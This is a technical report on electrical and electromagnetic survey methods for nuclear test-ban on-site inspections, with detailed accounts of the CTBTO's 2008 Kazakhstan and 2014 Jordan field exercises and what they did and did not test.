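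Geophysicists call ρ_a the *apparent* resistivity because it equals the true resistivity only if the ground is uniform. Otherwise it is a weighted average over everything the current passes through. The control box therefore takes thousands of readings with different sets of electrodes, and a computer searches for a pattern of resistivity that would reproduce them, a step called inversion. Many patterns can fit the same readings. Analysts usually choose the smoothest, so a sharp-edged void appears blurred.

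Electrodes spaced farther apart send more of the current deep. With four equally spaced electrodes, about half the signal comes from above a depth of 0.17 times the length of the array, so a cavity centred at a depth of 183 metres requires a line nearly 1.1 kilometres long. Gaya-Pique, Motschka and colleagues, in *Results of 2022 and 2023 OSI Field Tests for Non-Seismic Geophysical Techniques*, describe a line almost that long, with 128 electrodes 8 metres apart. The line has to pass over the target, so a few well-placed restricted-access sites could prevent inspectors from laying it.

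The voltage also becomes very small as the electrodes move farther apart. Sweeney and Mellors used a dipole-dipole array in Nevada, in which one pair of electrodes supplies the current and a second pair measures the voltage at increasing distances. With half an ampere in rock of 500 ohm-metres, and 20 metres between the electrodes of each pair, the voltage would be about 0.7 volts with the pairs 20 metres apart and 1 millivolt at 300 metres. They could get good readings out to 300 metres, which they counted as a depth of 150 metres. That is generous, because the usual plotting rule just halves the distance, and most of the signal comes from shallower ground. In general, they put the depth limit for direct-current methods at 100 to 200 metres.

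### Air-filled and flooded voids

Air hardly conducts at all, so current flows around an air-filled void. More of it flows through the ground above the void, which raises the voltage at the surface and makes the ground appear more resistive. If the current would otherwise flow evenly, the fractional increase in apparent resistivity directly above a spherical void of radius R at depth z is roughly (R/z)³.

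The 1-kiloton cavity would change the voltage by about 0.06 per cent. In the two field tests that Gaya-Pique and colleagues describe, the crews set their error limits at 3 and 10 per cent. Good readings repeat more closely than that, but ordinary variations in soil moisture would still mask such a small change. A void would change the voltage by 3 per cent only if its centre were no deeper than about three times its radius, or 48 metres for this cavity.

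Long tunnels are easier to detect. If the survey line crosses a tunnel at right angles, the voltage changes by about 2(R/z)², where R is the tunnel's radius and z is its depth. A tunnel 6 metres wide and 20 metres down would therefore change the voltage by 4.5 per cent. A tall rubble chimney should also change the voltage more than the original cavity would, because its top is closer to the surface.

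Flooding can reverse a void's resistivity anomaly. Groundwater usually contains dissolved salts, and water with a resistivity of 20 ohm-metres would conduct 25 to 100 times better than limestone at 500 to 2,000 ohm-metres. Current would concentrate in the void, and the ground above would appear less resistive. A highly conductive sphere can produce an anomaly up to twice as large as that of an air-filled one. But UBC gives fresh water a conductivity of 0.5 millisiemens per metre, equivalent to a resistivity of 2,000 ohm-metres, so a limestone cave filled with water that pure might produce no electrical anomaly.

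Sweeney and Mellors expected cooling melt, and possibly steam, to make a cavity conductive for months or years after an explosion. Inspectors who arrive within weeks might therefore have to look for a conductive anomaly even in dry rock. Sweeney and Mellors were unsure what state their Nevada cavity would be in after 27 years, but thought the rubble chimney would most likely be resistive by then.

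A change in the water table may be a better target, since it can extend far beyond the cavity. But inspectors would have no survey from before the explosion, so they would have to compare their measurements with the surrounding ground and any records from local wells.

### Electromagnetic surveys

Electromagnetic surveys need no electrodes. In a frequency-domain survey, an alternating current in a transmitter coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives currents in the ground. These currents produce a weaker magnetic field, which a second coil measures. This weaker field's strength and timing relative to the transmitter's field depend on the ground's conductivity.

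The field weakens as it goes down. Over a distance called the skin depth, it falls to about 37 per cent of its original strength:

skin depth = 503√(ρ/f) metres

Here ρ is the resistivity in ohm-metres and f is the frequency in hertz. At 100 ohm-metres and 1 kilohertz, the skin depth is about 160 metres. The formula applies well below radar frequencies.

| Resistivity | 100 hertz | 1 kilohertz | 10 kilohertz |
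|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ohm-metres | 159 m | 50 m | 16 m |
| 100 ohm-metres | 503 m | 159 m | 50 m |
| 1,000 ohm-metres | 1,591 m | 503 m | 159 m |

A survey may not reach as deep as these figures suggest, because the depth also depends on the distance between the coils. The CTBTO's crew in Austria used ten frequencies from 110 hertz to 56 kilohertz, with the coils 100 metres apart. In ground with a resistivity of 100 ohm-metres, the skin depth at the lowest frequency would be 480 metres, but coils that close together would reveal little about rock at that depth.

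A time-domain survey separates the two fields in time. The crew runs a steady current through a loop of wire and abruptly switches it off, which sets currents circulating in the ground below. These currents move down and outwards as they decay, and the instrument measures them while the transmitter is off, according to ASTM's standard for the method (2020). Early readings therefore measure shallow ground and later ones deeper ground. The currents reach a depth of roughly 40√(ρt) metres, where ρ is the ground's resistivity in ohm-metres and t is the time in milliseconds. At 100 ohm-metres, that is 40 metres after 0.01 milliseconds and 400 metres after 1 millisecond.

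Currents last longer in good conductors, so buried metal stands out. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Underground Utilities*, crews generally use the time-domain method to study geology, but it can also detect buried utilities, and its instruments tend to work better than frequency-domain ones in difficult surface conditions. Pellerin (2002) reports that very early readings can map buried infrastructure under clay where radar fails. Inspectors looking for a cable in a wet valley would do better with an instrument that takes these early readings than with radar.

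Both kinds of survey are much less suited to an air-filled cavity. No current flows in air, so the cavity only slightly reduces the signal that solid rock would have produced.

Controlled-source audiomagnetotellurics can reach greater depths. A crew puts the transmitter several kilometres away and measures the electric and magnetic fields along the survey line. The ratio of the two fields at each frequency gives an apparent resistivity, and lower frequencies reach deeper. Sweeney and Mellors describe the technique as one of the few electrical methods that can reach a deep cavity or chimney. Their transmitter was 6 to 7 kilometres from the site. If the inspection area is small, a transmitter that far away could be outside the boundary, where inspectors have no right to work.

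### Natural currents and voltages

Telluric methods use the natural currents that lightning and electrical activity in the upper atmosphere induce in the ground over wide areas, so the crew needs only electrodes and a recorder. The source varies constantly, but it affects neighbouring pairs of electrodes in the same way, so a lasting difference in the ratio of their voltages points to a difference in the rock. *E-field-ratio telluric techniques applied to cavity detection for OSI operations*, which considered inspections in the Soviet Union, examined the method partly because it requires little equipment. The paper included two test surveys in Nevada. The cube law for voids applies here too, so a small, deep cavity would barely change the ratio.

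Magnetotelluric surveys add magnetic sensors to estimate resistivity at different depths. They can reach very deep, but the low frequencies this requires take longer to record and show less detail.

Measuring spontaneous potential is simpler still. The crew measures the natural voltage between two electrodes that do not react with the soil, one fixed and the other moved from point to point. Groundwater flowing through rock produces such voltages, typically from a few to a few hundred millivolts, as do ore bodies and corroding steel. An explosion that changed the flow of groundwater or left a steel casing behind might produce an anomaly, but a spring or an old pipe might too, and the voltage alone does not clearly show the depth of the source.

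### Power lines, fences and pipes

Power lines induce currents in the ground at 50 or 60 hertz and at multiples of those frequencies. Crews can filter out these frequencies or measure at others. The CTBTO's resistivity instrument had a 50-hertz filter, and none of the ten frequencies in its electromagnetic survey is a multiple of 50 or 60. Filters help less if the interference is strong enough to overload the receiver.

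Metal is harder to deal with because it responds to the survey's own signal. A long fence or pipe can carry current hundreds of metres and produce an anomaly that looks like a deep conductor. At Salut, the 1985 Nevada test, Sweeney and Mellors found that the shaft's steel casing affected readings even on a line 40 metres away and hid any effect from the cavity and chimney. The casing would be an excellent find for an inspector, but a state could also cheaply scatter wire and scrap pipe across a site, giving the team many anomalies to check.

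Radar has a similar problem with objects above ground. Radio waves travel three times as fast in air as in ground with a permittivity of 9, so the echo from a vehicle 9 metres away arrives at the same time as the echo from a pipe 3 metres down. Shielded antennas reduce these false echoes, and the crew can note nearby vehicles and trees.

### What counts as an "electrical conductivity measurement"

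The treaty text, which the CTBTO (2023) reprints, does not define the phrase. The American commentary on the Protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, only repeats it. The definition matters because inspectors may use only the listed techniques.

In practice, the CTBTO interprets "electrical conductivity measurements" broadly. Gaya-Pique and colleagues, most of whom work there, include both resistivity tomography and frequency-domain surveys, although their poster gives their own views rather than the organisation's. CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Equipment Testing and Curriculum Development Activity* (2008) describes training future inspectors on both resistivity and conductivity instruments. Sweeney (2013) went further in *Electrical and Active Seismic Methods*, presenting audiomagnetotellurics and induced polarisation as methods for the continuation period. Induced polarisation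 measures how slowly a voltage fades after the current changes.

Teye (2025), in *A comparison study of magnetotelluric and electrical resistivity surveys*, also concludes that magnetotellurics could identify explosion cavities. In Ghana, Teye's magnetotelluric and resistivity surveys both located salty water in a borehole, and the magnetotelluric survey also indicated conductive zones far below it. But salty water is an unusually good conductor, so the result is weak evidence that the method could find a cavity full of air.

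No government seems to have publicly challenged any of these readings, perhaps because none has yet had to settle the question in an inspection. The strongest argument for a broad reading is that the treaty names a property of the ground, electrical conductivity, without specifying how to measure it. Resistivity tomography, both kinds of electromagnetic survey and magnetotellurics all produce estimates of conductivity, and telluric ratios at least compare it between places. The paragraph also gives the purpose as detecting "anomalies or artifacts", which should cover using an electromagnetic instrument to find metal.

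A state that wanted a narrower reading could point out that the same paragraph lists radar separately, which suggests that the drafters did not mean conductivity measurements to include every electromagnetic method. Spontaneous potential would be the easiest to exclude, since it measures a natural voltage that can change while conductivity stays the same. Induced polarisation is a borderline case because it measures a different property, but the same instrument records it during an ordinary resistivity survey.

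Mining companies routinely survey with electromagnetic instruments slung under helicopters, which is far faster than laying electrodes. Inspectors probably could not do this, because the Protocol's rules on flights seem to allow electrical surveys only on the ground.

Member states could settle much of the argument over the wording when they approve the equipment list. According to the American commentary, the inspected state may not exclude an instrument at the border if it is approved, certified and listed in the inspection mandate. A time-domain instrument on the approved list would therefore be much harder to challenge than one that inspectors had to defend using only the treaty's wording.

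## The 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan

The CTBTO first rehearsed a complete inspection in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had conducted 456 nuclear tests, 340 of them underground. In this integrated field exercise, inspectors worked through an invented scenario while another team played the inspected state. The inspectors correctly found no evidence of a recent nuclear explosion, as the scenario did not include one. But they did not try gravity or active seismic surveys, the methods best suited to finding a cavity, so the exercise is weak evidence that a real team could find a cavity.

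### The case against Arcania

The planners invented a state called Arcania, which had supposedly closed its nuclear test site in 1989. CTBTO's *Integrated Field Exercise 2008 (IFE08)* (2008) describes the trigger for the inspection as a seismic event of magnitude 4 and an unexplained release of caesium-137, a radioactive product of nuclear fission. A neighbouring state, Fiducia, also reported more military activity near the site. Johnson (2008), who observed the exercise, reports in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* that Arcania blamed a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometres from the estimated epicentre.

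The caesium was limited evidence of a recent test because it could have come from an older one. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so nearly two-thirds of any left by a 1989 test would still have been there in 2008, and wind can carry it with dust. Still, the imaginary Executive Council approved an inspection on 27 August. The inspection area measured 25 by 40 kilometres, or 1,000 square kilometres, the maximum the treaty allows.

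Wang Jun of the CTBTO led a team of 49 inspectors, with no more than 40 in the field at once. John Walker, a British disarmament expert, led the Arcanian side. The inspectors had much less time than the treaty allows. Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* reports that they had 17 days for fieldwork, and that Kazakhstan limited them to six hours a day for safety reasons. The area had almost no roads, so driving took up part of those six hours.

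### Narrowing the search

Fieldwork began on 4 September, and a crew installed the first seismic mini-array that day. Other work started slowly because an Arcanian official found broken seals on the equipment containers and insisted on checking the contents, and then storms grounded the helicopter. The CTBTO (2009) gives the length of the initial overflight as 764 kilometres. If the flight lines were spread evenly over the inspection area, they would be 1.3 kilometres apart.

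The CTBTO (2008) acknowledged in a news report during the exercise that craters, boreholes and derelict buildings from Soviet tests made it harder to spot anything new from the air. Arcania also declared a no-fly zone. After several rounds of negotiation, it let inspectors cross the zone with gamma-ray detectors, but without cameras or binoculars. Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch 2 from the CTBT Integrated Field Exercise in Arcania* that the two sides discussed putting blinds on the helicopter's windows. The inspectors found some radiation hotspots, most of which seemed to come from old tests.

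The seismic network did well. Wang said its 28 mini-arrays covered 80 to 90 per cent of the area. On 10 and 11 September the arrays detected and located several small blasts near the edge of the area, each equivalent to only kilograms of dynamite. Local people had apparently set them off, so the blasts tested the network more convincingly than charges the seismologists knew about would have.

The network was a little sparse, though. If the mini-arrays were evenly spread over 85 per cent of the area, they were about 5.5 kilometres apart. CTBTO staff later told member states that 3 to 5 kilometres was preferable and that detection was much worse beyond 6, according to a US diplomatic cable from September 2009. The cable also records that analysing the seismic data took four to five days. Iran's experts had expected at least ten days, longer than the exercise's initial period.

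Johnson reported that the team detected no earthquake aftershocks in the area. The earthquake was invented for the exercise, so there were none to detect. In a real inspection, their absence would have counted against Arcania, because a network this sensitive should still have been recording an earthquake's aftershocks two weeks later. The inspectors could not reach a firm conclusion about where the event had happened.

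They sent their progress report on 12 September, 16 days after the inspection's approval and well before the 25-day limit. It listed several suspicious sights:

- trucks and trailers beside a borehole where nobody was building anything
- a patch of scraped ground
- an orange trailer and a tent in a remote spot
- a new-looking concrete platform, about 4 metres wide, over another borehole

The planners had placed about a dozen such clues. The inspectors could not tell whether the ones they had found were connected, so they refused to rule out any part of the area, which annoyed the Arcanians. But they chose three places to examine first. That choice was the most important result of the initial period for the geophysicists, whose methods are slow, and it seems to have been based more on what people saw than on seismometer data.

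### Which techniques the team really used

The continuation period lasted from 14 to 22 September. *On-Site inspections as a tool for nuclear explosion monitoring* (Arndt, Gaya-Pique and colleagues, 2009) reports that the geophysicists looked for changes in the rock layers and groundwater, and for shallow remains of a test's infrastructure. They used radar for depths down to about 5 metres, electrodes down to about 100 metres, and artificial electromagnetic fields for 500 metres and more. They also carried magnetometers by hand and towed one beneath a helicopter.

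They could not have covered much ground on foot. Nine days of six hours each is 54 hours. In that time, one crew walking at 1 metre per second could survey less than 0.4 square kilometres with a magnetometer on lines 2 metres apart, or less than 0.2 square kilometres with radar on lines 1 metre apart.

The helicopter flew 624.5 kilometres for the magnetic survey. The CTBTO says the survey covered most of the inspection area. If it did, the lines must have been more than a kilometre apart, and the survey could not have detected a steel-cased shaft midway between two of them. With lines 100 metres apart, the same flight distance would have covered about 62 square kilometres.

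Accounts of the exercise disagree about several techniques. According to the CTBTO's annual report for 2008, the team did not apply gravity measurements, active seismic surveys or drilling. A brochure that the CTBTO (2008) printed in August, before the exercise, had included gravity mapping among the methods planned for the continuation period. *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a later poster by Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO, lists gravity as "not played". The annual report for 2009, CTBTO (2010), notes that a gravimeter was added to the organisation's core equipment only in the second quarter of that year.

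It is less clear whether the inspectors carried out electromagnetic surveys. Summers and Bramnik list electrical methods as not used in the exercise, except for a partial trial of the direct-current method, which uses electrodes. Yet the CTBTO's 2008 account describes and pictures inspectors using electromagnetic fields to reach deeper ground. Arms Control Today also mentions electromagnetic measurements, and the annual report records that the team used a newly bought system for measuring deep resistivity.

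The most likely explanation is that "not played" does not always mean "not used". Summers and Bramnik also label argon-37 measurements "not played", adding "demo only", although inspectors certainly collected gas for them. The inspectors probably did some real electromagnetic work too, but not enough to count as a proper test of the method.

| Technique | Use in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full, with about 30 mini-arrays |
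| Magnetic mapping | Partial, on foot and by helicopter |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited |
| Resistivity surveys with electrodes | Partial |
| Electromagnetic surveys | Some, probably as a demonstration |
| Gravity mapping | None |
| Active seismic surveys | None |
| Resonance seismometry | None |
| Drilling | None |

The team therefore had little chance of finding a small, deep cavity. Neither the radar nor the electrode measurements would have reached deep enough, and electromagnetic surveys hardly respond to an air-filled void.

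### What Arcania was hiding

On 15 September Arcania opened an area it had kept closed since the start, supposedly because of unexploded ammunition. At the same time it declared a 2-by-2-kilometre restricted-access site inside that area, the largest the treaty allows. Walker also ordered the inspectors to stay 500 metres away from three of the site's sides, which increased the closed area from 4 square kilometres to about 7.5.

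Wang objected that Arcania could not restrict access outside the site. The treaty supports this objection, since inspectors may work right up to the boundary. When Walker refused to yield, Wang announced that the team would leave. After a call with the imaginary director-general, the two agreed on a flight over the site with gamma-ray detectors.

The compromise saved the inspection but didn't help the inspectors find out what was at the site. Arcania had been preparing a nuclear test when the earthquake struck. The orange trailer was meant to hold instruments, the tent covered a borehole, and a trench for cables ran between them. Since nothing had exploded, there was no new radiation to detect. Ground-penetrating radar or a handheld magnetometer would have been much better for finding the trench and cables, but the crews would have needed to walk over the site. On 21 September, with one day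 of inspection left, Walker let Wang visit the site but kept him away from the trailer and collected a soil sample for him.

Wang called the scenario "very dubious". He pointed out that the treaty does not cover preparations for a test, and that most nuclear-armed states still maintain their test sites, so inspectors could see similar equipment where no test was imminent. Walker replied that a real inspection might also have nothing to find, and that false leads were a fair part of the exercise.

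Inspectors do need practice with false leads, as Walker says, but a scenario without an explosion can only test whether a team avoids a false alarm, not whether the same team would have missed a real test. Malcolm Coxhead, who was leading the drafting of the inspection manual, noted that an exercise can't include a real nuclear explosion.

### Telling old tests from new ones

The inspection area at Semipalatinsk contained about 30 boreholes from old nuclear tests, so the geophysicists had real explosion sites to measure. They detected underground changes from these tests, some of which took place more than 20 years earlier. George Tuckwell, a geophysicist on the team, gave altered groundwater as an example. Some effects of an underground test therefore last for decades, and ordinary field instruments can detect them.

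The exercise provides much less evidence of how sensitive the methods would be in a real search. The inspectors could see many of the old boreholes and craters, so they knew where to measure. Many Soviet tests were also far larger than 1 kiloton. To estimate a detection rate, one would need to know how many of the 30 or so sites produced an anomaly, and how many similar anomalies the team found where there had been no test.

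The old tests also made the inspectors' main task harder. A resistivity survey can show that the groundwater is unusual, but it does not show whether the cause was an explosion in 1985 or one last month. A state could therefore try to hide a new test by conducting it among the remains of old ones.

Argon-37 is much better for this purpose because it decays so fast that none would have remained from the Soviet tests. The inspectors drilled holes a metre deep, pumped air from the soil into large plastic bags and took it to a mobile detector that China had donated. Matjaž Prah, who led the radioactivity sub-team, called the gas "something like a smoking gun" and said that it does not occur naturally, though soil contains small natural amounts.

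But the exercise did not really test whether the team could tell old from new. Arms Control Today reports that the Kazakh hosts forbade soil sampling and did not allow the analysis of air samples, so the exercise's controllers made up those results. The annual report lists argon analysis among the team's activities, but this is consistent with a demonstration of the detector. Summers and Bramnik add that the donated gamma-ray equipment did not meet the agreed specifications. The evidence therefore falls well short of supporting Wang's later claim that the team would have found any relevant radioactive substances.

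### The evaluation and the follow-up

Evaluators watched the fieldwork, interviewed participants and surveyed them. By January 2009 the wider review had produced almost 900 observations. Many of the problems were practical. For example, modern generators clogged on Kazakh diesel, which cut off the camp's electricity. Others concerned the rules. According to the US cable, the people playing Arcania did not know some of the inspected state's key obligations, and the team needed better procedures for marking the boundaries of the inspection area.

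In May 2009, 60 experts met near Vienna for a workshop on the lessons of the exercise. They recommended prioritizing logistics, field operations and the detection of radioactive substances. The cable lists active seismic methods among the main points of discussion, along with visual observation and infrared imaging. Iran and Brazil objected to automatically approving workshop recommendations, and the signatories' technical working group could not agree to endorse them. The CTBTO still used the lessons in a plan for developing inspections up to 2013.

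The United States did not take part in the exercise. In 2001 the Bush administration had stopped joining discussions about inspections and withheld its share of the funding for them. A few American specialists still went to Kazakhstan as independent observers or evaluators. The US absence mattered because few countries know as much about what underground tests leave behind. Wang told the working group in 2009 that the technical work had clearly lost intensity after the Americans left. The United States had returned by then, and its delegation was proposing changes to the inspection manual.

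The geophysical equipment improved slowly. In 2009 the CTBTO tested its gravimeter in Finland and Hungary and bought 20 more mini-arrays. But when its staff presented their ideas for equipment that August, the American delegation complained that most of it was for shallow electromagnetic surveys and did not reflect what countries had learned in the field. According to the cable that reported this complaint, nearly all the nominees for the next round of inspector training had no experience of nuclear matters or inspections.

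*Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-19* (Sweeney 2011) found that the equipment list for aftershock monitoring was relatively complete, but that radioactivity sampling and multispectral imaging still needed considerable work. Walker later led the evaluation of the next full exercise, in Jordan in 2014, and told Inter Press Service that this exercise was clearly better than the one in Kazakhstan.

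## The 2014 exercise in Jordan

In late 2014 the CTBTO held its second integrated field exercise beside the Dead Sea in Jordan. This time the scenario included a secret nuclear test, and the inspectors worked out where it had supposedly taken place. Their main evidence was radioactive gas, which the organisers had added to the samples. They also used almost every geophysical method the treaty allows, including gravity and active seismic surveys, neither of which the team in Kazakhstan had tried. But hardly any of the survey results are public, so the exercise is weak evidence that these methods can find a test site.

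### The case against Maridia

Jordan represented an invented state called Maridia. In the scenario, the International Monitoring System recorded a magnitude 4 event there at 5:54 a.m. on 28 October and then detected xenon-133 coming from the country. A neighbouring state, Alluvia, also detected xenon-133 at a station of its own and requested an inspection.

The fullest public account is *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015) by Jenifer Mackby, who attended as a technical observer. She reports that Maridia had an answer to each piece of evidence. It blamed the shaking on an earthquake, in a region where three tectonic plates meet, and the xenon on a plant to the southwest that made a medical isotope from 20 to 31 October. Both explanations were plausible, and in real life they might have lost Alluvia some of the 30 votes it needed. The exercise did not test this because it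 began after the Executive Council had given its approval.

The 40 inspectors flew from Vienna on 7 November and began fieldwork on 11 November, two weeks after the event. By then, only about 16 per cent of the original xenon-133 would have remained. The organisers shortened the initial period to ten days, ending on 20 November, and the continuation period ran from 22 November to 4 December. The team stayed at its base on Fridays out of respect for local custom, so the continuation period had 12 field days for gravity, magnetic, radar, electrical and active seismic surveys. A real team would have at least 32 days for these surveys if the inspection ran its full 60 days.

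The inspection area covered about 1,000 square kilometres, from the shore of the Dead Sea, 420 metres below sea level, to mountains 1,854 metres above it. The CTBTO brought 150 tonnes of equipment and used 15 of the 17 techniques it counts in the treaty. It left out drilling, which was too expensive, according to a paper by four young researchers in a CTBTO collection (2026). It also left out resonance seismometry, which was still on the list of undeveloped techniques three years later, according to *Use of Data from Seismic Measurements in the Kylylahti Region, Finland* (2017).

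The exercise probably cost about $20 million in total. Mackby, writing after the exercise, reports that the CTBTO spent $10 million and that the European Union and ten countries contributed another $10 million. The CTBTO's own magazine gives the same figure for the contributions. They included the value of borrowed equipment, over 40 tonnes of which the CTBTO later returned to the governments that had supplied it. Kimball (2014), in *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise*, gives a lower estimate of $10.3 million, including equipment and services that governments contributed. The exercise in Kazakhstan cost about $6 million.

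### How the organisers staged a nuclear test

Nobody has ever tested a nuclear weapon in Jordan, so the organisers had to create the evidence. Experts from seven countries, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, wrote the scenario. Several had worked on real nuclear tests. Their leader, Ward Hawkins of Los Alamos National Laboratory, said the group considered 150 possible locations.

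The group gave the inspectors a computer-modelled record of the magnitude 4 event and set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals. For the other geophysical surveys, it buried shallow targets such as pipes and borehole casings (Labak, Sussman and colleagues, 2016, *Use of Geophysical and Remote Sensing Techniques During the Comprehensive Test Ban*). It also injected radioactive noble gases into some of the inspectors' samples before the field laboratory analysed them.

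Some parts of the exercise were more realistic than others. A buried steel casing is a fair test for a magnetometer, because a real tester might well leave one behind. Spiking the samples fairly tested the laboratory's ability to detect real radioactivity, but it could not show whether gas from a real explosion would have reached the surface, because the organisers decided that it had. The gravity crews had the least realistic task. The CTBTO's 2013 brochure on the exercise explained that a gravity anomaly could indicate a cavity left by a nuclear explosion, but there was no such cavity in Maridia.

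During the exercise, a control team also fed the inspectors information to keep them within the scenario. *Operations Support Centre and International Data Centre Interactions during IFE14* (2015) describes how some of it came from the CTBTO's data centre through the support office in Vienna. On 24 November Hawkins said that the inspectors were more or less where they should be. Such steering makes sense in an expensive exercise, because a team that spent a month searching the wrong area would leave much of its equipment unused. It also makes the team's success less impressive, because the organisers had an interest in the team finding the right area.

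### From 29 areas to two

The inspectors began with satellite images, a helicopter flight over the whole inspection area and drives along its roads and tracks. They looked for fresh landslides, scraped earth, new roads and roads that led nowhere. Their aerial photographs included military sites and some buildings that turned out to be chicken coops.

By 20 November the inspectors had marked and numbered 29 areas of interest, which they called polygons. According to their progress report, they had carried out 137 missions in the initial period, including sampling and laboratory work at the base. They soon ruled out several areas in the south, where they had found nothing of interest, and concentrated on areas 18 and 29.

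In area 18, a short dirt road ended at a patch of newly laid stones and a locked, grated door in the side of a hill. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. Maridia had lost the key, so they pushed a tube past the door and pumped out some air for analysis.

Area 29 was an old quarry. A pipe with wires coming out of it stuck up from the ground, nearby buildings had cracks, and someone had freshly ploughed the land next to the site. Satellite images showed that the road to this part of the quarry had improved since September. None of this was proof, since quarries have pipes and good roads, and an earthquake could have cracked the buildings. But the signs were more suspicious together, and the images at least showed roughly when the road had changed.

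The inspectors therefore picked out both areas almost entirely by sight. Aftershock monitoring was the only geophysical method they could use before 22 November, and no public account says it led them to either area.

### Four seismic events and some hungry rodents

The team installed 18 seismic stations, compared with about 30 in Kazakhstan. They would have been 7.5 kilometres apart if spread evenly over the inspection area, well beyond the 3 to 5 kilometres that CTBTO staff recommended after the 2008 exercise. At a spacing of 4 kilometres, they would have covered less than a third of the area. The inspectors sensibly placed them according to the estimated epicentre, but much of the network would have been in the wrong place if that estimate had been incorrect.

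The mountains caused more trouble than the seismologists expected. They had practised on easier ground in Austria and Hungary. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2016) describes the variations in height around the Dead Sea as a considerable challenge. An earlier summary, *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2015), stresses that accurate locations depended on precise station data.

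The inspectors also needed permission from landowners to install equipment, and often had to leave it unattended. Rodents chewed through cables almost every day, so the team lost some data. The losses were probably small, but real aftershocks become rarer each day, so a team could not make up for a gap by recording for longer.

By the end of the initial period, the network had detected four local seismic events. The inspectors identified one as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock. The four presumably included the organisers' three chemical explosions, though no public account matches the explosions to the detected events. If so, a seismologist who mistook one of these blasts for an aftershock would have misidentified its physical source but interpreted it as the exercise scenario intended.

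Four events is also surprisingly few, because the team aimed to detect events down to magnitude −2. At the earthquake rate of the Nevada test site, a network that sensitive would record more than 150 natural events within 10 kilometres of a given point in ten days. The Dead Sea lies on an active fault, so it is unlikely to have far fewer earthquakes than Nevada. Either the inspectors reported only the events they considered relevant, or the network missed most of the small ones. Gestermann and colleagues compared the network's sensitivity with the region's past earthquakes, but their published summaries give no figures.

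### What the other surveys found

At the start of the continuation period, a crew returned to area 18 to check whether there was a tunnel under the hill above the locked door. They used stakes, tape and orange spray paint to divide the ground into squares of 4 square metres, and measured gravity with a gravimeter.

The method was reasonable for this purpose. A long tunnel of radius R at depth z reduces gravity directly above it by 2πGΔρR²/z, where G is the gravitational constant and Δρ is the difference in density between the rock and the air. The reduction is about 24 microgals for a tunnel 3 metres wide and 10 metres down, in rock with a density of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre. A good field gravimeter can detect this on level ground, but on a rough hillside the errors in the terrain correction could be just as large. The crew would have had a better chance close to the entrance, where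 the tunnel would be shallower.

Such a fine grid is also very slow to survey. At the usual rate of 32 to 80 readings a day, one crew could have covered between a fifth and a half of a football pitch in the 12 field days available. The crew could use so fine a grid only because they already had a door to start from.

No public account gives the result of the gravity survey. Malcolm Coxhead, the Australian official who led the Maridian side, wrote in the organisation's magazine, CTBTO Spectrum (2015), that more and more investigations at area 18 showed no evidence of a nuclear explosion, which was correct because the scenario placed the explosion in area 29. Coxhead does not mention gravity or say whether there really was a tunnel behind the door, and the lack of evidence for an explosion does not rule out a tunnel.

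The other surveys are even less well documented.

| Method | What is known about its use | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | 18 stations | Four local events by 20 November |
| Gravity mapping | Survey above the locked door in area 18 | None |
| Magnetic mapping | Used; buried casings and pipes as likely targets | None |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Used, at an unreported location | None |
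| Electrical measurements | Included resistivity tomography | None |
| Active seismic surveys | Used for the first time in a full exercise | None |

In the CTBTO press release *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014), the team leader, Gregor Malich, said that geophysical methods at the final site had found signs "consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion". These signs may have been little more than the organisers' buried pipes and casings, and a steel pipe is also consistent with a quarry.

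The organisers could easily calculate and publish how many targets each method found and how often a crew reported a target where there was none, because they knew how many targets they had buried, at what depths, and which of them the crews surveyed. Neither Labak and colleagues nor Sussman, Macleod and colleagues (2015), in *Geophysics, Remote Sensing, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) Integrated Field Exercise*, give these figures in their summaries, though both groups explain that the exercise was meant to test the methods.

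The exercise showed that crews could use these methods within a single inspection, alongside the other inspection work. *Current Status and Future Development of Geophysical Techniques for CTBT On-site Inspections* presents this as its contribution. It is an achievement for a team with 12 field days, but mostly one of planning and transport, and a survey can run on schedule and still miss the cavity.

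### How Maridia slowed the search

Maridia had instructions to protect its interests using the treaty's provisions. It began on the night the inspectors arrived, when it refused to accept their mandate because of vaguely described legal issues. The two sides negotiated until late, and the team still started work within the treaty's deadlines.

One dispute began when a cap came off a pipe above the locked door in area 18 while an inspector was wiping the pipe to check for radioactive particles. Maridia's senior representative objected that inspectors had to ask before touching anything. He demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the team from the site and suggested that the inspector might have to leave the country. The inspector replied that the cap's fall was a surprise and that the hinge had already been broken.

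The complaint came at a convenient time for Maridia, because the inspectors wanted to bring in two geoprobes the next day. These are large machines that make holes up to about 5 metres deep for sampling gas in the soil. They needed flatbed trucks, and the Maridian representative said that permission for such equipment usually took three weeks. When the team asked to visit another location, he said that he would have to consult the landowners.

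The geoprobes arrived on 26 November, the fifth day of the continuation period. The delay was only a few days, but the xenon results came in by 2 December and fieldwork ended on 4 December, so another week would probably have left the inspectors without their best evidence. If Maridia had insisted on the full three weeks, the exercise would have been over by then. A real inspection could have continued, but three weeks is four half-lives of xenon-133, so only a sixteenth of the gas would have remained.

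A real inspected state could also have argued that the geoprobes were drills and needed a separate Council vote. The organisers evidently treated them as sampling equipment, since they listed drilling among the techniques the exercise left out. That seems the better reading, because a geoprobe makes only a shallow hole in the soil, but the argument might still have gained the state a few days.

When the team took an interest in area 29, Maridia declared a restricted-access site there, citing security risks. Coxhead also mentions a local radiation hazard and commercial secrets. A quarry can have both, but the inspectors had come to look for radiation, so a radiation hazard was an odd reason to keep them out. The two sides then negotiated the details of each survey, and the inspectors eventually used a geoprobe in area 29. The public accounts do not make clear whether they used it inside the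 restricted site.

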